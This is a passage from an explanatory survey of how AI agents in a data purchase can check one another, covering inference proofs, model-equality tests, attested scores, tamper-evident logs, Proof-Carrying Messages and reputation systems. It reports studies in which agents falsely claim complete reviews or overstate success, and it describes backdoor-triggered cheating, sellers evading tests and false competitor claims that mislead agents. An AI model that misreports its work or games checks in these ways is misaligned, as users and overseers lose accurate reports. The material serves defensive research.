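This takes three million multiplications. In the modular arithmetic that these systems use, if the numbers in *r* come from about two billion possibilities, the chance of missing an error in *C* is at most about one in two billion. Modern proof systems extend the idea to a whole model and use the commitment so that the verifier doesn't need the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

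Proving time has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) estimates that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply if every token needs its own proof. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proves 4,096 tokens from a larger model in a minute and a half on one GPU. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. In the table, the zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the others from Solberg. The systems used different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable.

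| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary fast installation takes to read the same text.

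Suppose the seller's agent makes 200 calls to its model while cleaning the file, each of 4,096 tokens. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, proving them all would cost about $13, which is affordable in a deal with $250 to gain. But generating the proofs would take one GPU about five hours, and the seller promised delivery within an hour. The buyer would also have to download about 28 GB of proofs and spend about an hour checking them on one processor core.

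Sable's and FlashProve's proofs also cover only a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic whose results vary slightly between machines. The seller has to run that version, and in Solberg's tests on ordinary text, its preferred next token differed from the usual model's at about one position in seven. Sable's proofs reveal enough intermediate values that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models. By default, FlashProve proves only one token of a reply.

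Song's design keeps the ordinary arithmetic and commits the provider to its hidden system prompt as well as its weights. It saves work by checking random samples of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could do just under half of the computation wrongly on every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerated share from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. Even with sampling, proving a reply from a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. The design also keeps the prompt secret, so a buyer learns that the prompt hasn't changed but not what instructions it contains.

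### Comparing outputs with a reference model

A buyer that gets neither attestations nor proofs can still test a service by sending the same prompts to it and to a trusted copy of the advertised model. Language models choose words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often answer differently. The buyer therefore has to compare statistical patterns over many answers.

One suitable statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy. The tester measures the average similarity between pairs of answers from the service, adds the average similarity between pairs from the reference model, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a service answer and a reference answer. If the service runs the reference model, the expected result is zero.

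For example, suppose the advertised model answers a certain question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while a cheaper substitute does the reverse. Two answers from the same model agree 52% of the time, and two answers from different models agree 48% of the time. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, the statistic is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48, or 0.08. The value from a real sample will vary by chance, so the tester repeatedly shuffles which answers count as the service's and checks how often the shuffled answers give a value at least as large as the original.

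Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this statistic with a simple measure of string similarity. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, their test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights. A provider can cause such a difference without fraud, for example by compressing the model to save memory or adding a watermark.

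Occasional substitution is much harder to catch. In the yes-or-no example, a tester with about 95 answers from each source would detect a full-time substitute 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the service uses the substitute for one request in ten, the difference in "yes" answers shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, and the tester needs about 9,500 answers from each source for the same accuracy. Song considers low-rate substitution undetectable from the visible text alone.

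For an unknown agent, the bigger difficulty is finding a reference to compare its answers with. The seller's hidden prompt, memory and tools all change the agent's answers, so the test would flag an honest seller that only added instructions about politeness. A dishonest seller that recognises test questions can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one.

If the service cooperates, a fingerprint of the model's internal values is better evidence of what it runs than its text output. *TOPLOC* condenses these values to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier with its own copy of the model processes the same text and compares the fingerprints. In the researchers' tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt, and a seller with a secret prompt won't share it.

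### Attested test results

These checks establish which software ran, but the buyer needs test results to learn whether that software is any good. In an attested evaluation, a tester runs a known test on an agent and signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the agent and the test. When the seller later attests that it is running software with the same hash as the tested agent, the buyer can apply the score to that software. Running the test in protected memory can keep the model hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the seller.

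*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists earlier systems that attest a model's accuracy, fairness and safety scores, and describes them as a more efficient alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends this approach to large generative models on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. It assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, so the 2025 attacks apply to it.

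An authentic score can still be misleading. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited 84 passes by five agent configurations on a test of professional tasks. They checked whether the test's own grading program reproduced the result, whether the agent had computed its answer rather than inventing or copying it, whether it had reported its work truthfully, and whether five more runs scored in the same band. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On a second test, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met them, and unstable scores across runs were the main reason for failure. Attesting the test would not have prevented most of these problems, because it guarantees only that the run happened, not how the agent got its answer.

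An agent's inconsistency matters to a buyer that needs one good result. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of passing five times in a row, so a signed statement should give the number of runs as well as the best score.

Whether a good score predicts behavior under other prompts depends on which parts of the agent the tester hashed. If the hash covers only the model, a seller can take a model with an excellent honesty score and add a prompt that tells it to lie about its data. If the hash covers the model, prompt and tools together, the seller can't change any of them and keep the score, but customers' messages will still differ from the test questions. If an agent behaves honestly in 300 out of 300 test conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of conversations drawn from the same mix. That limit doesn't apply when an attacker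 searches for a message that makes the agent misbehave. A developer could also train a model to cheat only when a message contains a secret phrase, and the model would pass every test that doesn't include the phrase.

An attested score is better evidence of competence than of honesty. If an agent was tested on thousands of similar addresses, its score is a reasonable guide to how well it will clean the next file. But as Hu and Rong observe, a proof can show that an agent followed its policy correctly even if the policy is harmful.

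### Programs that read each other

If two agents could read each other's complete code, each might be able to work out what the other would do. Game theorists have studied this using the prisoner's dilemma. An example of the dilemma is two agents that agree to swap datasets at the same moment, with each secretly choosing whether to send real data or junk.

| | Other sends real data | Other sends junk |
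|---|---|---|
| **Agent sends real data** | 2 for each | 0 for the agent, 3 for the other |
| **Agent sends junk** | 3 for the agent, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

An agent gets 1 more by sending junk, whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents both send junk and get 1 each instead of 2.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once and both players are selfish.

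The program is fragile because an extra space in one copy makes both defect. It also works poorly for a buyer and a seller, because one is told to pay little and the other to charge a lot, so their full texts never match. They would need to agree on shared code for the decision that matters, such as whether to deliver after payment, and show that this code controls that decision.

An agent that showed its code would also reveal secrets, such as the most a buyer would pay. Two kinds of proposal therefore aim to show only whether the code has a given property, without revealing the code itself.

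The first uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a program run on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result. The seller encrypts its code and sends it to the buyer. The buyer runs a checking program on the encrypted code, and the program signs its answer with the buyer's key. The seller decrypts the answer, confirms that it is a plain yes or no, and returns it. The signature shows the buyer that the seller didn't invent the answer. However, the seller can't see which question the program answered, so the buyer could have asked "Would this agent accept $700?" instead of "Does this agent deliver after payment?" Computing on encrypted data is also far slower than ordinary computing.

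The second puts a copy of each agent into a sealed environment, where the copies read each other's code. Only a short verdict, such as "deal" or "no deal", leaves the environment, which then deletes everything else. This is faster and lets both sides inspect each other at the same time, but they have to trust the hardware, which has the weaknesses that the interposer attacks exposed.

In both cases, a seller can show honest code and run something else. Attestation partly addresses this by tying the inspected code to the key that signs the deal, but it can't show that no other program is involved. Even if the inspected agent is honest, a second program on another machine could replace the file before it is sent.

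The other objection is more serious for agents built on language models. In Tennenholtz's example, the whole decision fits in two sentences that the other program can compare letter by letter. A language model's decisions come from billions of numbers, and no existing program can reliably tell from those numbers whether the model will keep its promises. A buyer could inspect ordinary code around the model, such as a rule that releases the file automatically once payment arrives, but would still have to rely on tests to judge the model itself.

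### Does being alike justify cooperation?

Two agents that can't read each other's code may still know that they tend to decide alike. If both run on the same model, each might reason that if it cooperates, the other probably will too. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning because it treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Causal decision theory rejects it because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

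Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) express this idea as a formula in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, where *b* is the probability that the other agent would make the same change of plan. Suppose both agents plan to send real data, and one considers switching to junk data. If the other switches too, both get 1. Otherwise, the first agent gets 3. Switching therefore earns the first agent 3 − 2*b* on average. If *b* is above one half, that is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating.

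The researchers then told nine language models that they were playing the prisoner's dilemma against an agent with a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Each cooperation rate is based on ten decisions, and stronger models have since been released.

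The source of a score had little effect on the models' choices. In a second experiment with five of them, the prompts attributed the score to one of ten comparisons. Some were relevant, such as earlier choices in the same kind of game, but two compared only random die rolls and coin tosses. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the score reflected only random noise. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the meaningless score reached 100%.

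The models also overestimated how alike they were. Kundu and colleagues had them compare answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models' answers rarely agreed, so when told the true agreement rate, they almost always defected. They earned an average of 1.02, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. When the models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave high scores, cooperated more and earned 1.62. This cooperation depended on a mistaken belief, which a cheat could exploit by imitating the buyer's style of reasoning.

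Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that binding contracts worked best in a comparison of other ways to get models to cooperate. Models scored 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 with no mechanism, on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

The buyer in the $1,000 purchase should therefore give almost no weight to a seller's claim to run on the same model. The claim is easy to make, and even if it is true, the two agents have different instructions. They also choose at different times. Once the buyer has paid in advance, the seller already knows what the buyer did, so it can't learn anything more from their similarity about whether it will get the money.

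## How can an agent tell whether a reported event really happened?

A digital signature shows which key signed a message, so a liar can validly sign a lie. This matters because much of what a seller says is about events that the buyer's agent didn't see. Before the $1,000 sale, the seller's agent might make three such claims:

- The company's sales director approved this sale.
- The cleaned file passed its tests for duplicates and errors.
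- The company delivered a similar dataset to a past client.

To check these claims, the buyer's agent needs a record written by someone who could see the event and who isn't the seller's agent.

### How often agents misreport their own work

An agent can report something false even when nobody wants it to lie. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on twelve models by having them review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Each agent's final report was compared with the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review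 missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

A true statement about tests can also support a false conclusion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims, or 69.3%, overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the work to a branch other than the one the user's request tracked. Similarly, a dataset can pass a test for duplicates because the cleaning program deleted half the good records.

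### How an append-only log works

An append-only log is a list of records that its operator can add to but can't change without detection. Certificate Transparency, the public record of web certificates, uses a tree of hashes for this. With four records, A, B, C and D, it works as follows:

1. The operator's software hashes each record, giving *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*.
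3. It hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get a single root hash, then signs the root and the number of records. This signed summary is a checkpoint.

To prove that record C is in the log, the seller sends C and two hashes, *d* and *ab*. The buyer's agent hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and combines that with *ab* to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, C was in the log when the operator signed. Changing one character of C would change every hash above it. The two hashes, called an inclusion proof, let the buyer check C without seeing A, B or D.

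Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof has three hashes for a log of eight records and about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log of a million.

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show each to different customers. Witnesses make this harder. A witness is an outside party that signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier checkpoint the witness has seen.

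An inclusion proof doesn't show that the record was true when somebody wrote it, or that the log is complete.

### Who writes the record?

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log is signed and passes every check for tampering. It lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, delivered four from the same account. If the agent left an email out before signing the log, checking the signature can't detect the omission. Zhao therefore separates checking for tampering from checking for completeness, which requires a second record that the agent doesn't write.

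Another email in the example has an approval logged only in the agent's own chat interface, which recorded that a user clicked "confirm". The firm's authorisation server, which issues approvals for a named recipient and attachment, logged no approval for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the firm's claim.

Most agents have no second record to check a reported event against. In all sixteen agent frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined, only the software that drives the agent wrote the record. Even the best of the AI and human readers noticed only half of the changes the researchers made to such records. Zhao cites a related test in which a log kept outside that software exposed all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a hash chain over the software's own log exposed none.

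The best second writer depends on the claim.

| Claim | Weak record | Better record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approved this | The agent's note that somebody clicked "confirm" | An approval server's record of the exact item and price | Whether the person understood the request |
| The tests passed | The agent's summary | A record from a separate service that ran the tests | Whether they were the right tests |
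| We delivered to a past client | The seller's delivery log | A receipt signed by the client | Whether the client is independent and was satisfied |

### Proof-Carrying Messages, step by step

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol that attaches such records to the claims an agent sends. It depends on a separate service called the signer, which holds all the keys and keeps an append-only log that the agent can't write to. If the seller used it, the test claim would work like this:

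1. The seller's agent asks to run the tests. The signer decides whether to allow this and records the decision.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the tests and reports the result to the signer over its own connection. The signer marks the result as independently recorded. If the agent ran the tests itself, the signer would mark the result as self-reported.
3. The agent writes its message to the buyer and attaches the relevant records, with inclusion proofs and a checkpoint. The signer signs the whole message.
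4. The buyer's agent checks everything against the signer's public key, which it must already hold. It doesn't need to contact the seller or the signer again.

The check gives each claim one of three results. A claim is *proven* if an independent record establishes it. It is *unproven* if the seller's agent sent no evidence, sent only its own report, or sent evidence that doesn't settle the question. It is *failed* if the evidence is invalid or doesn't support the claim, or if the claim is badly formed. An unproven claim may be true, but the buyer's agent would have to rely on the seller's word.

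Matching a record to a claim is hard because an agent chooses the names of its own actions. For example, it could name the reading of a harmless file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve that action, and present the approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of the protocol would have accepted this. The current version requires three linked records: the action the agent requested, the question put to the person, and the person's answer. The receiver can also require the approval to match the present request, so that an agent can't use approval of a $5 refund to support one for $50.

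Some test commands report success even when the tests fail, for example those with "|| true" added. The protocol rejects any claim about such a command, even if the executor really ran it. A command without this flaw can still run an empty set of tests, so the buyer should say in advance which tests it will accept.

### The test with 712 lies

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages generated from real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 types, including invented events, edited records, reused messages and expired permissions. Ghosh labelled the messages by what had actually happened, not by any checking program's output.

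The protocol accepted 10 of the 712 lies, rejected 626 and flagged 76 as unproven. Ghosh compared it with plain A2A, which does not check message content, and with models of six deployed protocols.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 |
| uAgents, which signs each message with the sender's key | 702 |
| Signed web requests with checks for reused messages | 682 |
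| SCITT receipts, which show that a record is in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | 509 |
| AP2 payment mandates | 504 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Signing messages barely helped, because the sender itself was lying. Receipts from a log exposed many forged records but few false claims that cited true records. The payment mandates exposed most lies about permission but none of the 450 lies about tests, web connections and files. A receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and signed web requests would still have accepted 365 lies.

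The protocol accepted 69 of 83 honest messages, flagged 12 because their senders hadn't asked the receiver to match an approval to the request, and wrongly rejected 2. It marked all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's own report as unproven. Two separately written checking programs gave the same result for every message. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes and takes about a millisecond to verify.

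The comparison probably makes the protocol look better than it is, because Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and built the six rivals from their specifications instead of running their software. In an earlier run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh then fixed several faults and enlarged the test. The final version still missed both of Ghosh's main targets, to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims (it proved 97.4%). A real cheat could also succeed more often than the 1.4% failure rate suggests, because a cheat that knows which lie works can use it every time.

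### Stale records

All 10 accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since been changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. Under the protocol, a sender can claim only that an event happened, so the records were genuine even though the situation had changed.

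A data seller could test a good file on Monday and send a different one on Tuesday. The buyer's agent can set a maximum age for evidence, or reject any that is older than the last change it knows about. It can check a file more reliably by comparing the hash of what it received with the hash in the record. If the two match, the file hasn't changed since the test.

The test record would also need to contain the file's hash, or the seller could attach a genuine test result for one file to another. The current version of the protocol doesn't record what the tests ran on. Ghosh has designed a way to record this for a later version, along with a form of evidence that includes every record from the claimed event until the evidence is sent. Each record is linked to the one before it, so the sender couldn't leave out a later failure. This would add roughly a kilobyte per record.

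### Records the seller leaves out

The seller also chooses which records to show. Suppose an honest seller delivers good data 95% of the time and a bad seller does so 50% of the time. If the buyer picks ten past sales at random and all ten went well, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.50)¹⁰, or about 600. But if each seller has made 30 sales and picks its own ten, the bad seller has a 98% chance of having at least ten good sales to show. The likelihood ratio is then barely above 1, even though every record is genuine.

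Inclusion proofs don't show whether a reported event happened. *CATP* (2026), which describes signed receipts for agents' actions, notes that a receipt establishes an entry's place in the log supplied but doesn't cover later entries or undisclosed logs.

Zhao recommends defining the question before seeing any records, by naming the policy, the period, the records that would settle the matter, who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, a buyer's agent could ask for the payment processor's records of every sale the seller made between September and November, instead of "some past deliveries". One proven failure would contradict a claim that every sale went well. Supporting the claim would require evidence that the list is complete. Without that evidence or a proven failure, the agent can't decide whether the claim is true. The records might also omit sales paid for in another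 way.

### When the seller controls the recorder

Proof-Carrying Messages assume that the signer and the executor are honest. The seller's company can run both services itself if it is honest but its agent is mistaken or hijacked, because the company wants an accurate record. But a dishonest company can make its signer record tests that never ran, and the records will pass every check. Ghosh says that anyone who controls a trusted signer's key can fabricate evidence. In the current version, the same key signs messages, permissions and checkpoints, so a single leak exposes all three. Witnesses offer some protection for the checkpoints, but none for the messages or permissions.

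At first contact, the main obstacle is confirming that a reported event really happened, because the buyer's agent may never have heard of whoever signed the seller's record. Suppose 90% of honest sellers can show a record of passed tests, but so can 30% of cheats, because they control or have bribed the recorder. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so seeing the record raises the probability that the seller is honest from 0.50 to 0.75, still below the 0.80 the buyer needs. If an independent service keeps the records and only 5% of cheats can corrupt it, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 0.95.

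The buyer's agent should therefore prefer a signer run by a company with its own business to lose, such as a large cloud provider or marketplace. It should get the signer's key from that company, not from the seller. Hardware attestation of the signer adds little protection if the seller owns the machine.

### Receipts from a past client

For the claim about a past delivery, the client is the obvious second writer. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whichever service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for what it received. Applied to a dataset, it would work roughly as follows:

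1. The client's system receives the file and computes its hash.
2. It writes a receipt with the hash, the time and the result, encrypts it so that only the owner of the seller's agent can read it, and signs it.
3. It publishes the encrypted receipt to a public append-only log.
4. The owner finds the receipt in the log, checks the signature and decrypts it.

The seller's agent never holds the client's key, so it can't forge a receipt or alter one after the client has published it. Creating a receipt takes less than half a millisecond of computing. But Figuera designed the system to let owners check their own agents, so a seller that wanted to persuade a new customer would also have to disclose the receipt's contents.

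A client colluding with the seller can sign a receipt for a delivery that never happened. The client may also be the seller under another name, so the buyer's agent has to check the client's identity too. The agent could also look for a matching payment, although colluding companies can easily pay each other. Such evidence is rare in the open registries. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a finding that over 98% of feedback records in three ERC-8004 registries declare neither a payment nor a task.

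Missing receipts are just as hard to interpret. An agent leaves no trace if it avoids services that issue receipts, and a log operator can return ten valid receipts while hiding ten others. Figuera suggests publishing to several independent logs, downloading a whole log, or getting the operator to sign a statement that its answer is complete. The bigger problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts for someone else's benefit, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

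### Records that anyone can recompute

A marketplace may offer to check sellers itself and award a badge, so that the buyer doesn't have to check them. The buyer then has to trust that the marketplace followed its own rules. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes publishing the underlying data so that anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

Kroehl's system, MolTrust, keeps records of dealings between agents that both parties sign, and commits them to a blockchain. For groups of organisations that share admission rules but don't trust one another, Kroehl adds a check with five conditions, all of which must hold:

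- At least 31 days have passed since the group published its thresholds, with no valid objection.
- At least 101 members have passed a filter for fake identities.
- The members fall into at least four independent clusters, judged by who endorses whom and not by how they describe themselves.
- No member has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than 33% of it.

Normally somebody has to measure whether such conditions hold, and everyone else has to trust that party. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem and argues that public recomputation removes it. Recomputation lets anyone check the calculation, but not whether the data is true. If two colluding companies sign a record of a delivery that never happened, everyone who recomputes a score from it gets the same wrong answer. Kroehl also argues that requiring two signatures means a forger must steal a key. This protects established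 companies, but a cheat can invent two companies and generate keys for both. The system looks for overlapping endorsements to catch this, but Kroehl says nobody has yet tested those filters against a serious attack.

Recomputation solves a different problem from Proof-Carrying Messages. It can expose a marketplace that breaks its own rules, while an independent executor can provide evidence that a test took place. By June 2026, MolTrust had been running for three months with a few dozen agents, and one organisation still ran the registry. The five-condition check had only been demonstrated on a test network.

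### False claims about competitors

A seller can also lie about its rivals. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between software packages by reading the publishers' own descriptions. In one example, a package called connreef has a more recent release than its rival, poolwarden, and 69 times as many weekly downloads. Poolwarden's description falsely claims that connreef's developers have frozen it and that poolwarden is its maintained successor. The agent believes this and installs poolwarden. Defences that look for prompt injection don't detect the lie because the description contains no instruction.

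An agent may be unable to tell from the registry's data whether a rival has really stopped work. Louck and colleagues instead check whether the speaker has standing, the right to make that kind of claim about that subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but it may make a claim about someone else's only if the platform has authorised it to do so for that kind of fact. The registry already records who published each description, so the agent can apply the rule without finding out whether the claim is true.

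One experiment used 72 pairs of package entries, made from 24 basic pairs in three versions each. The versions varied how strongly the other facts favoured the honest package. With no defence, the attacker's false sentence worked in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached to the attacker's package, it still worked in 69, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, even though the signature covered only who had published the package.

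They then tried several defences with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and measured how often each one also changed the agent's choice between honest packages.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Present each description as its publisher's statement | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that claims about other packages are unchecked | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Keep the suspect sentence but attach a disclaimer | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
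| Remove the suspect sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Remove every description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Naming the speaker made no difference to the attack. The model repeated that the publisher had said the rival was retired, and then reasoned as if that were true. The disclaimer worked much better, but it sometimes backfired because the model mistook it for an official warning about the honest package.

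Removing sentences can harm a publisher. In pairs where the program removed something, only 28% to 42% of the description remained, partly because the program often cut innocent text. The researchers recommend removing text only when a separate check finds a claim about a competitor. In a test across two models, this stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. The separate check flagged 0.9% of 645 ordinary pairs. But when the researchers repeated the check on 600 of those pairs with another model, the two models agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either had flagged.

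Models also differ widely in how easily such a sentence persuades them. Across thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates ranging from 0 of 24 decisions for GPT-5.5 to 87.5% for Mistral Nemo. When the sentence was removed, 10.3% of the successful attacks still worked, although in some of those cases the model may have preferred the attacker's package anyway.

The rule does not stop a seller from lying about itself, since every seller has standing to describe its own product. It can also suppress a true warning, such as one from a developer who has found a security flaw in a rival's package. Louck and colleagues suggest that platforms authorise recognised security teams to issue such warnings.

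In the data purchase, a rival might say that the seller has lost its licence to the dataset. The buyer's agent shouldn't switch sellers on the rival's word, but it could ask the data's original owner, who has the authority and the records to answer.

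## Can ratings and references from others be relied on?

A past customer can report on a seller better than a rival can, because it received the goods. If enough past customers report what they got, a buyer's agent can estimate how the next sale will go. This estimate assumes that the reports are true and come from different customers, but on one open registry a cheat can write more than 300 reports for a dollar.

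### From reports to an estimate

Suppose a seller has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate the probability that its next deal will go well as

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer with no reports scores 0.5. A seller with seven good reports and one bad one scores 0.8, and a seller with eight good reports and no bad ones scores 0.9. The formula comes from the beta distribution, which gives the relative likelihood of each possible success rate after a set of reports. The formula treats every rate as equally likely before any reports arrive, which has the same effect as giving each newcomer one good report and one bad one.

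In the $1,000 data purchase, the buyer needs a probability above 0.80. Three good reports bring a seller to exactly 0.80 and a fourth to 0.83, so four would be enough, partly because the formula starts newcomers at 0.5. If only one new seller in five delivers good data, the buyer could start from 0.2 instead, with the same weight, and would then need seven good reports.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow a report to be partly good and partly bad, and reports on larger sales can carry more weight. Forty good reports on $5 sales give a score of 0.98 if each counts as one. If each is weighted by the sale's value, with a $1,000 sale counting as one, the score is only 0.55.

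A rating system can also give older reports less weight. If each new report reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 20%, a seller with twenty good sales followed by three bad ones scores 0.51 instead of 0.84. The drawback is that even a seller with a perfect record can never score above 0.86, because its old successes keep losing weight.

The last adjustment discounts reports from raters the buyer has little reason to believe. If a rater has given the buyer good advice eight times and now reports eight good deals with a seller, the eight deals count as about 3.6, which gives the seller a score of 0.82. Reports from a rater the buyer knows nothing about count as zero. At first contact the buyer often knows none of the raters, so the seller would still score 0.5, however many ratings it had.

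Ratings can't always be relied on, because people can build up good ones before committing fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had gained by praising each other and making some honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Honest customers can also leave a misleading record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer a check for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Staab and Muller (2010), in *MITRA*, a comparison of trust models, point out that good conduct may be specific to a relationship, as when a mother is kind to her own child. Similarly, a data seller may take great care with a large regular customer and very little with a stranger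 that will buy only once.

### What a seller without ratings can offer

Long before language models, researchers on multi-agent systems proposed several sources of evidence for a buyer that has never dealt with a seller and can't find anyone who has.

A seller can carry references from agents it has already worked with and show them to possible buyers. *Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) proposes this because a buyer needs time to build up its own experience, and other agents may not bother to share theirs. In the paper's tests, agents using these references found good partners faster than agents using models without them.

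As with its sales records, the seller can show only its best references, and it can write some itself under other names. The references it presents are therefore most useful when the buyer can identify the customers who gave them and those customers have good reputations to lose. If a seller has no references, the buyer can't tell from this whether it is an honest newcomer or a cheat that recently changed its name.

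The buyer can also generalise from similar sellers. In *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2010) have agents form stereotypes from their experience with known partners and apply them to unknown ones. Suppose a buyer's agent got good data from eighteen of twenty sellers that held a company credential and from four of ten that didn't. Using the beta formula, the agent would put a new seller's chance of delivering good data at 0.86 if it holds a credential and 0.42 if it doesn't.

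If an agent trusts unknown sellers because they resemble good ones, a cheat can fool it by copying the features good sellers share, so the agent should generalise only from features that are hard to fake.

Stereotypes can also be unfair to honest sellers that resemble bad ones. A buyer that refuses every seller without a credential never learns that some of them are honest, so its estimate stays at 0.42. Stereotypes may also change how sellers behave. Şensoy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) found that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player's bias can give others a reason to defect. Similarly, a seller that expects distrust whatever it does gains little by being honest.

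Agents may also pass on their stereotypes. *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) shows that this can help a buyer that has little other information, and that stereotypes can help an agent detect bias in the opinions it receives. But even when many agents repeat a stereotype, it may be based on only one agent's experience.

### Trust passed along a network

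A buyer that doesn't know a seller's customers may know somebody who does. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for file-sharing networks, extends this idea to a whole network. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents that have served it well. An agent's score is the total trust it receives, with each share weighted by the giver's score. The scores depend on each other, so the algorithm starts with rough values and recalculates until they stop changing. In every round, it returns a fixed part of the trust to a few agents chosen in advance. Without this step, a group of cheats that rated only each other would keep all the trust it received.

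For example, suppose Ann's agent is the only one in a network chosen in advance, and the program returns 20% of the trust to it in each round. Ann's agent gives 90% of its trust to Bob's agent and 10% to a data seller that once served it well. Bob's agent gives all its trust to Ann's.

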